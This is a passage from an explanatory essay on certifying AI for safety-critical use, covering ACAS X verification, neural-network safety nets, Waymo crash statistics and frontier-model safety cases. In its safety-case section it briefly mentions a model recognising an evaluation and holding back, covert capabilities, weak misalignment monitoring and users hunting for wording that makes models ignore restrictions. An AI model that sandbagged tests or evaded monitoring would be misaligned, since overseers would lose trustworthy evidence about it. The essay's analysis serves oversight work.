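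- costs, which are very high for a collision and low for disturbing the pilot.

The name Markov means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. The computer then finds the cheapest action in every state by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards. If *Jₖ*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* steps left, the update is:

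*Jₖ*(*s*) = minimum over actions *a* of [ cost of *a* + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *Jₖ₋₁*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all the states *s′* that could come next.

An invented example has two states, "on course" to collide and "clear". The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 100 for an advisory. At each step, an aircraft on course has a 50 percent chance of staying on course without an advisory and a 10 percent chance with one. An aircraft that is clear has a 1 percent chance of drifting back on course, with or without an advisory.

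| Steps left | State | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of an advisory | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On course | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 200 | Advise |
| 1 | Clear | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 100 + 10 = 110 | Stay silent |
| 2 | On course | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 10 = 105 | 100 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 129 | Stay silent |
| 2 | Clear | 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9 | 100 + 11.9 = 111.9 | Stay silent |

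With two steps left, the best action is to wait, because the problem may resolve itself and there is still time to advise later. No one wrote a rule about waiting. If the designers raise the penalty for a collision to 10,000, the penalty in that state is 600 for staying silent and 300 for advising, so the entry changes to "advise". Engineers change the system's behaviour by adjusting the model or the penalties and rerunning the calculation.

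The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, uses this method. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. The method produces a table with a score for each advisory in each state on a grid. In flight, the system looks up the nearest entries and chooses the advisory with the best score.

### Is ACAS X machine learning?

ACAS X is not a learned system by the earlier test for learnedness, because an engineer who lost the table could rebuild it exactly from the model and the costs. Dynamic programming, which produced the table, needs no trials or examples of correct advisories. Some writers call ACAS X machine learning, perhaps because a computer produced its logic, or because reinforcement learning solves the same kind of problem by trial and error.

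Kochenderfer and colleagues expected engineers to build their models of sensors, pilots and aircraft using data from operational records. The estimates drawn from those data play the same role as M and D in the pitch-hold example.

The ACAS X table is still opaque, even though it was not learned. Anyone can look up an entry and recompute the costs behind it, but nobody can take in the whole table or summarise its behaviour in a few sentences.

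### From a worry in 2010 to a standard in 2018

Kochenderfer and colleagues saw in 2010 that this could complicate certification. Little about certification would change if engineers used the optimizer only to help them write better rules. But if the computed logic itself flew on the aircraft, it "may not be directly comprehensible by an engineer", and the safety community would need confidence in the methods that generated it. They expected rigorous simulation and flight tests to remain the core of the certification process.

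The industry accepted the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that RTCA and EUROCAE published performance standards for ACAS Xa, DO-385 and ED-256, in October 2018 and standards for ACAS Xu in December 2020. The FAA's technical standard order TSO-C219 makes DO-385 the minimum standard for ACAS Xa equipment.

The table fits the conventional certification process better than its size suggests. Once everyone agrees on its values, the table is an exact requirement, and the program that looks them up is ordinary software that engineers can trace and test. The hard question is then whether the values are right. However, the acceptance of ACAS X is weaker evidence about other unreadable systems because the FAA led its development and had years to become familiar with the method.

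### Checking 649 billion entries

Dynamic programming finds the best table for a given model, but the model can be wrong. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for problems this might cause while ACAS Xa was still in development. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No table can prevent every such collision, since the aircraft may already be too close. They therefore checked whether each advisory was safe and, if not, whether a different one would have been safe.

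For each advisory they worked out a safe region, the intruder positions from which following the advisory would avoid a near collision. Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. The aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder is at the same height and will come within 500 feet horizontally before then, the advisory is too late.

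Jeannin and colleagues wrote such regions as formulas that hold for any starting speeds and pilot delay. They then used KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove that an aircraft starting in a safe region and following the advisory cannot have a near collision. They also compared the formulas with the table at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of its grid values.

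Assuming that pilots took three seconds to respond, either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory would have been safe at 97.7 percent of the points. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory was unsafe but a different one would have been safe. In one case the aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above, which was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would have passed each other's height at a safe distance. The table gave "do not climb", so the aircraft levelled off and the intruder descended onto it about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft met, which the developers began improving.

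Many of the 15 billion points would not end in a collision. The analysis assumes the pilot follows one advisory forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. It also assumes both aircraft fly straight, and it leaves out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight for the ground or other equipped aircraft.

The check also covers only the grid points, and most real encounters fall between them. ACAS Xa blends the scores of neighbouring points, so an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. Engineers at least know the formula for the blending. Jeannin and colleagues note that checking the corners is enough where they all have the same advisory.

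The engineers found a design error by exhaustively checking a system that nobody had trained. The readable logic of MCAS had also contained a design error. They could find the error in the table because they had defined safety independently of it.

### Squeezing the table into a network

The ACAS Xu table for turns first took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it about 180 times smaller by removing points where the scores changed smoothly. The reduced table still had 120 million states with five scores each, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. For older aircraft computers, it had to be smaller than about 120 megabytes.

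Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) tried both folding the table to remove repetition and training a neural network to copy it (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) developed the network further and compared it with decision trees (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

| Version of the table | Size | States where the best advisory changed |
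|---|---|---|
| Folded table, one of the most faithful settings | 493 MB | 0.36% |
| Decision trees | Up to 100 MB | Over 6% |
| Neural network, 2016 | 2.4 MB | 2.07% |
| Neural network, 2018 | 2.4 MB | 2.02% |

Ordinary training reduces the average error in the network's scores, but the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. For turn advisories, this increased agreement with the table from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent.

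An error rate of 2 percent still means a different advisory in about 2.4 million states. But the network had about 18 percent fewer near collisions than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues think this is because the network varies smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one nearest point to the next. They also warned in 2016 that the simulations concentrated on near misses and that neural networks raised "significant certification concerns".

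The large network was also 50 times slower than the table. In the 2018 paper, the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft would lose vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 weights and takes five inputs: the distance, two angles and two speeds. The first set of networks had 25 percent more near collisions than an updated table. After the researchers made the scores easier to learn and changed how they chose the correct advisory during training, the near-collision rate fell to slightly below the table's, though the networks reversed the direction of their advice somewhat more often.

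These experiments show that an average is weak evidence of safety. Two sets of networks of the same size, trained on nearly the same table, differed by more than a quarter in simulated near collisions. Julian and colleagues also pointed out that simulation cannot cover every state, so they suggested proving properties of the networks mathematically.

### Proving that no bad input exists

Formal verification of a network starts with a claim such as "if an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network never rates 'clear of conflict' best". A program called a solver then searches for an input for which the claim is false. If it shows that none exists, the claim is proved for every input it covers, including those between grid points.

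Verifying the network is hard because its units can be on or off in so many patterns. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers usually verify have 300 units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. For any single pattern, the network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily, but there are too many patterns for a solver to go through one at a time.

A network with two units shows how this works. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. The solver has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1 by itself, so a quick bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. When *x* is positive, the second unit is off and the output is *x*. When *x* is negative, the first unit is off and the output is −*x*. The output is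 at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim. On a large network, good bounds show that many units are always on or always off in the region, so the solver never has to split on them.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver of this kind and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any network earlier methods could handle. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies, and splits on a unit only if it has to.

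The researchers wrote ten properties for the networks, and the networks satisfied most of those that Reluplex could settle. One property that failed required the network to output "clear of conflict" or repeat the previous advisory when that advisory was a weak left turn and the intruder had a large vertical separation. The solver found an input for which the network did neither. This counterexample is useful because engineers can look up the same state in the table and see whether the network or the table is at fault.

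Members of the same group later replaced Reluplex with Marabou, a faster solver that accepts more kinds of network, and checked four of the properties on all 45 networks. Those 180 checks and six more on single networks have become a standard test. Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and refuted it in 47.

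A proof about a single advisory doesn't show how the encounter ends, because the system gives a new advisory every second while both aircraft move. To check a whole encounter, engineers use reachability analysis. They take a set of starting positions, use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give there, calculate everywhere the aircraft could be one step later, and repeat. If the resulting sets never include a near collision, no encounter that starts in the original set can lead to one. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer used this method to prove that simplified networks modelled on ACAS X were safe, as long as the aircraft manoeuvred within stated limits. With looser limits, they found encounters that might be unsafe.

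### Larger networks, smaller claims

Verifiers can now handle networks thousands of times larger than those for ACAS Xu, but they prove much less about them. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Each claim was that the classifier's answer would stay the same under small changes to the pixels of a single photograph, so it didn't cover any other photograph. An ACAS Xu property, by contrast, can cover every encounter within a range of distances, angles and speeds.

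The type of network also matters. The competition included two small vision transformers, image networks of the same general type as language models. The team behind the winning tool had proposed this test and simplified the networks to make them easier to verify. The winning tool proved 123 of the 200 claims about them. Another tool, ACT, returned a result of "proved" for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues explain that almost none of the claims in this test are false, so it may not expose a faulty tool. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other tests.

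One way to verify a network that relies on a camera is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the pictures. The competition included a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, joined to such a generator. The combined network takes only four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 claims about it. However, the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, one with an insect on the lens.

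For language models, even listing the possible inputs is infeasible. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces of text, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs only eight pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only queries the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all, so practical methods need a domain whose structure they can exploit.

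*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a narrower claim, that very small changes to GPT-2's numerical inputs would not change its next word. At one setting, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. It had to double an estimated margin of error, because multiplying the margin by only 1.5 certified 54 percent but got some wrong. The doubled margin produced no errors in the researchers' tests, which is good evidence but not a proof.

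Authorities would also have to trust the verifiers, which contain bugs like any other software. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result, or missing counterexample, for the winning tool and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Most verifiers also model networks in exact arithmetic, while an aircraft computer rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse the code itself, including its rounding, and found that networks of 64 to 512 units were at the limit of what the tools could handle. The ACAS Xu networks are within that range, but image networks are far larger.

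### Safety nets

Another design leaves the network's mistakes in place and stores corrections for them. Engineers compare the network with the original table at every grid point. Wherever their outputs differ, the engineers copy the original table's entry into a small second table, called the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

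Mathieu Damour and colleagues introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. They divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network throughout each box, so their guarantee also covered the points between grid values. But they fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only intruders with no vertical separation left.

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a larger study, along with the code to reproduce it. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, and checked every grid point.

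| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

At the grid points, the combined system always gives the same advisory as the table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's objective on generalisation more strongly than any statistical bound, since the error there is zero. The approach also solves the problem of retraining, because engineers could recheck all of VCAS in half an hour at the speed measured on an ordinary workstation processor, about 46 microseconds per answer.

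The guarantee has limits. Real encounters fall between grid points, and the system moves each one to the nearest point before looking for an answer, so it loses the smooth behaviour that Julian and colleagues credited for their network's good results in simulation. It would also reproduce any mistake in the table, such as the early "do not climb" that Jeannin and colleagues found.

The saving in memory is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, and the tables for HCAS and VCAS are much smaller. Both systems return only the best advisory, which fits in one byte. A plain list with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the safety-net versions take, and it would need no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact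 storage would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, but its plain list could also be cut to about 17 MiB by packing two advisories into each byte.

Networks might be worth using at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu has around 1.2 billion states for each part of the table. If the networks still got only 0.35 percent of them wrong, and each correction took 13 bytes, the safety net would need about a twentieth of a byte per state. But a full table is more complicated to copy, so the error rate could rise. The 2026 design also discards the scores, which the real ACAS Xu needs because it combines them when its sensors are uncertain or several intruders are near.

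Even a neural network that copied the table perfectly would fall under the draft rules for learned systems, which only go up to level C. Christensen and colleagues think a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, which would require level A. Cofer proposes allowing networks with a few well-defined inputs up to level A, which would suit this case better.

### What few inputs and a reference function each contribute

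The ACAS Xu networks have two advantages over most learned systems. They have only a handful of inputs, and a reference function gives the right answer at each grid point.

When a network has few inputs, engineers can prove things about it without reading its weights, even if nobody knows the right answer everywhere. The ten ACAS Xu properties are partial requirements, and a solver can check them without the table. Another test in the 2026 competition came from Collins Aerospace, whose networks use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. There is no formula for the correct lifetime, but several tools settled all 62 claims, such as the claim that the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 of the readings change. Such proofs reduce the problem of opacity, but they cover only the requirements that somebody thought to write.

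A reference function supplies the missing requirements, which are the part of the problem that comes from learnedness, but it doesn't reduce the number of inputs. Developers who trained a network to copy an existing image-processing program could get the right answer for any picture, but they could never check every picture. Even if each of the 128 squares in GE Aerospace's tiny runway images could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ pictures, compared with 36.5 million grid points for VCAS. A runway detector that works from camera images has neither a reference function nor a set of inputs small enough to check in full.

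## Generality: many tasks and open environments

To certify a system, analysts need to know what it is for before they can list its hazards, and how people will use it before they can say how often it fails. Everybody understands the purpose of a network that finds runways in camera images, but a system with many tasks may have no settled purpose or pattern of use. Even when a system has a single, clear task, its pattern of use may be uncertain if it operates in an open environment.

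### Hazards come from functions

A safety assessment begins with a list of functions. For each one, analysts ask what would happen if the function stopped, gave a wrong result, or acted when it should not. For a runway detector that guides automatic landings, part of the analysis might look like this:

| What goes wrong | What happens next | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|
| No position, with a warning | The crew breaks off the landing | Minor or major |
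| Wrong position, which another sensor contradicts | The autopilot disconnects near the ground | Major or hazardous |
| Wrong position, which nobody notices | The airplane leaves the runway | Catastrophic |

The reasoning behind each row has three steps:

1. A failure is a departure from what the system should do, so someone must first state what it should do.
2. The harm depends on what the aircraft and crew do with the output, so analysts must know where the function fits.
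3. The harm determines the severity class, and with it the targets the developer must meet.

Boeing went wrong at the second step of its MCAS analysis, when it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. With a general-purpose language model, analysts can't complete the first step. Suppose a model states that an 1,800-metre runway is 2,400 metres long. The error has no safety effect if a novelist asked, but it could contribute to a catastrophe if an airline dispatcher did. The model's weights and answer are the same in both cases, so analysts can't assign a severity class to the model alone.

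If a cautious authority assumed the worst use and put the whole model at level A, the developer would have to meet the strictest target for every task, even harmless ones such as writing limericks, and would still need to define failure for each one. Stating the function broadly, as "answer requests helpfully and safely", does not help either, because two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a contract summary that leaves out the arbitration clause meets that requirement.

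### A failure rate needs a pattern of use

A failure rate is an average over the situations a system meets. If a share *wᵢ* of its use falls in situation *i*, where it fails with probability *pᵢ*, the overall rate is

*p* = Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*

Suppose a system fails once in a million uses in ordinary conditions, and once in a hundred in a rare condition that makes up 0.1 percent of its use. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the rare condition grows to 1 percent of use, the rate rises to about 10⁻⁴, roughly nine times as high, even though the system is the same.

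The designers of automatic landing systems could fill in the shares because meteorologists had measured winds for decades and the FAA specified the headwinds and crosswinds to assume. When some of the use is of a kind that nobody has tested, the formula gives only a range. If that share is *u*, and the system fails at rate *r* in the rest, then

(1 − *u*) × *r* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*

If one use in a thousand is untested, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in a thousand, even if the system passed every test.

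Developers of popular language models have a great deal of data on what people ask, but it describes past use, and a new product or group of customers can change the mix of requests within weeks. Some users also deliberately search for wording that will get a model to ignore its restrictions, whereas the gusts of wind that an autopilot must handle occur by chance. These users publish what they find, so a flaw that ordinary users would encounter once in ten million requests can become common overnight.

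Engineers can't calculate a system's failure rate when neither its function nor its pattern of use is fixed, because they can't count the failures or choose a representative set of uses.

### Ten billion cases and a googol

People often attribute the problem to the number of possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table compares a short prompt with the inputs of two narrower systems, assuming a computer can check a million inputs a second.

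| Input | Possible inputs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| Five numbers at 100 levels each, as in a small collision-avoidance network | 10¹⁰ | Under 3 hours |
| 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁸⁶ years |
| 128 grey squares with 256 shades each, as in GE Aerospace's runway study | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | 6 × 10²⁹⁴ years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so a complete check is feasible for the first row and hopeless for the other two. But the number of possible inputs can't by itself explain why language models are so hard to certify. The runway network in the third row has only one narrow job, yet it has far more possible inputs than the 20-token prompt does.

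Hoeffding's bound limits how far a test result is likely to be from the true error rate, and it does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. The bound does require test inputs drawn in the same proportions as in real use and a way to mark each answer right or wrong. For the runway network, a team can fly representative approaches and measure the airplane's true position. A team testing a general language model would have to decide which requests are representative, then find someone able to mark a legal summary, a chemistry plan and a condolence letter.

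Very similar images also nearly always have the same right answer, because changing one pixel does not move the runway. Testers still have to check that the network's output is equally steady, but they know what it should be. In a text request, though, adding "not" can reverse the right answer, so a good result on one prompt is weaker evidence of how the system will handle similar prompts.

### Driverless cars: one task on many kinds of road

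Driving is a single task, and most people agree on what counts as doing it badly. But its environment is open, because a car may meet a fallen tree, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or roadworks that appeared overnight. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published safety record for a learned system of this type.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Loupia (2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, where human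 drivers would have had about 1,026.

Random variation in a count of 185 would only move the reduction to somewhere between about 79 and 85 percent, so chance can't explain the result. The benchmark is a more likely source of error. Waymo knows about nearly every contact its cars make, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Its published method adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries and for the areas where its cars drive, but reasonable analysts could choose different adjustments. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

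An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found a large reduction. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance in Waymo's own comparison. Crash rates also differ between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. If a company expanded mainly in cities where it performs worse, its overall crash rate would rise even if its software stayed the same.

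The software changes, however. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars may look different today from those that drove many of the recorded miles. How much this matters depends on the type of crash, because a new version can gather enough evidence about some types much sooner than others. The table shows how far a new version would have to drive without an event to demonstrate, with 95 percent confidence, that it meets each standard. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, and the last column assumes five miles per ride.

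| Standard | Rate | Event-free miles needed | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' injury crashes | 3.8 per million miles | 0.8 million | 2 days |
| American road deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 2 years |
| Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, at 20 miles per hour | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 60 billion | 460 years |

The second row comes from a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND. Waymo can find out within days or weeks whether a new version injures people more often than human drivers do. Finding out the same for deaths would take about two years, and Waymo will have replaced the software several times by then. Reimer's caution therefore applies much more to the rarest and worst crashes than to the headline figure.

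A fleet on the road can provide useful evidence because human drivers crash often enough for statistics to show when another driver is safer. At 20 miles per hour, their injury-crash rate is about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is higher than the limit for a major failure condition in aviation. A car crash also harms few people, and a car in trouble can usually stop. An airline would have to accept losing airliners to collect the same kind of evidence.

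### The freeway suspension

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Sataua reports.

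Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company had already paused them that year after similar incidents in May, and made corrections before resuming them from late July. The DMV found that its cars had continued to enter construction zones despite those corrections.

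Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not add to its count of injury crashes, although a car driving at speed into a closed lane could kill a road worker. Construction closures make up a small share of all driving, so even a high failure rate in them would barely change an average over 270 million miles.

The DMV could act without waiting for statistics because driving has a clear intended function. A car that enters a closed road has failed, whether or not it hits anything. The department also had a simple restriction available, which was to bar Waymo's cars from California's freeways while they kept running on city streets. The cars can return once Waymo shows that they safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

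### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Developers of frontier language models have no equivalent rule for most of what their models do. They mostly argue that a model won't cause certain very serious harms, rather than that it performs its function correctly. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts these arguments into four kinds. A developer may argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy despite having the ability, or may defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers.

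An argument from inability might run like this:

1. Causing a given harm requires certain skills.
2. Testers gave the model tasks that need those skills and tried hard to get its best performance.
3. The model failed.
4. The model therefore can't cause the harm, whatever anyone asks it to do.

A conclusion that a language model is unable to cause a given harm covers every prompt and every user, so it does not depend on specifying an intended function or a pattern of use. It resembles the limit on an autopilot's authority, which restricts the damage from a fault whatever its cause. But engineers design that limit and can keep it when they revise the autopilot. The model's inability is a by-product of how far its training has progressed, and developers are working to make the next model more capable.

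The third step is also getting harder to establish. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. A failed task can help to mark the upper limit of a model's ability, but a solved one shows only that the limit is higher. METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with these tests. It still judged, based partly on background trends and information that Anthropic supplied, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, a longer METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.

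A model may also fail a test it could have passed, because the testers prompted it poorly or because it recognised the test and held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities and notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's report is one of the fullest attempts to make such a case, and it proceeds harm by harm. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's three threats: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The list is not exhaustive, so the case has the same weakness as a data requirement that covers only "known" variations in runway images.

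Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, that the expected harm from misalignment appearing only in some contexts is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. A certifier would want to know how many events per hour or per year "low" allows.

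In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

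The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Their reasoning still matters for certification. If the argument depends mostly on a model's limited ability, it gets weaker with each more capable model, and the reviewers did not think the other parts of the argument were ready to replace limited ability.

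A second review, for which METR had much more access, suggests that the remaining safety margin may be small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must rely more on safeguards, which work only where they are switched on. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between then and April 2026, according to The Next Web.

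AI also differs from aviation in what happens when a safety case is unconvincing. An aircraft without a certificate does not enter service. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's current safety policy abandons an earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

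Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing AI before the science is ready to support it. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. By contrast, an aviation auditor can check whether a touchdown simulation meets the one-in-a-million limit because the FAA has defined the touchdown box.

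Even a perfect argument from inability, which shows that a model can't cause a particular harm, would give no assurance about most of the model's work. A model that can't help build a weapon may still misread a contract or give a pilot the wrong runway length.

### Two sets of rules in the EU's AI Act

European lawmakers wrote separate rules to deal with the missing function. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The rules for high-risk systems depend on that purpose and follow a logic close to that of a hazard analysis. A provider must manage the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that it has chosen in advance to suit the purpose.

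The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Providers of these models mainly have to document them and publish a summary of the training content. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model's capabilities and the damage it could cause. They set no standard for correct answers, and no authority has to approve the model before release.

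The two sets of rules connect when a company gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the corresponding duties. The system can be tested against a specific function only once it has that purpose.

Aviation law follows the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which start from a system's purpose and are in a different chapter from the rules on general-purpose models. EASA wrote its first proposal on trustworthy AI in response to those requirements. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants for the intended function, operational limits and human role before they discuss detailed routes to approval. One of its recommended questions is "What should the system not be used for?", which an applicant with a general language model would have trouble answering completely.

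EASA's 2024 concept paper included language models in the agency's long-term plans, but its guidance covered only machine learning and deep learning. Later issues were to cover other techniques. In September 2026, EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI conference.

Language models may enter aviation sooner as office tools. EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. An engineer could ask a language model to draft the code for the pitch-hold law, and colleagues could review and test that code against its requirements as though a person had written it. The evidence would concern a short program with a known function, so nobody would need to certify the model. The benefit disappears if checking the code takes as long as writing it, or if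 reviewers come to trust the drafts and read them less carefully.

### Pilots are learned, opaque and general too

The most natural objection is that authorities already license human pilots, who have all three properties. Pilots learn their skills through training, nobody can inspect their brains to predict what they will do, and they can do many tasks besides flying, such as filing a tax return. If pilots can be trusted with an airliner, perhaps certifiers are asking too much of machines.

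In the United States, an airline pilot normally needs at least 1,500 hours of flight time and must pass a written and a practical test. New airline pilots then fly under supervision, and they have regular medical examinations and simulator checks. These requirements provide little statistical evidence of reliability. Under the failure-free testing calculation used for opaque systems, 1,500 hours without a failure would show only that a pilot fails less than about once in 500 hours.

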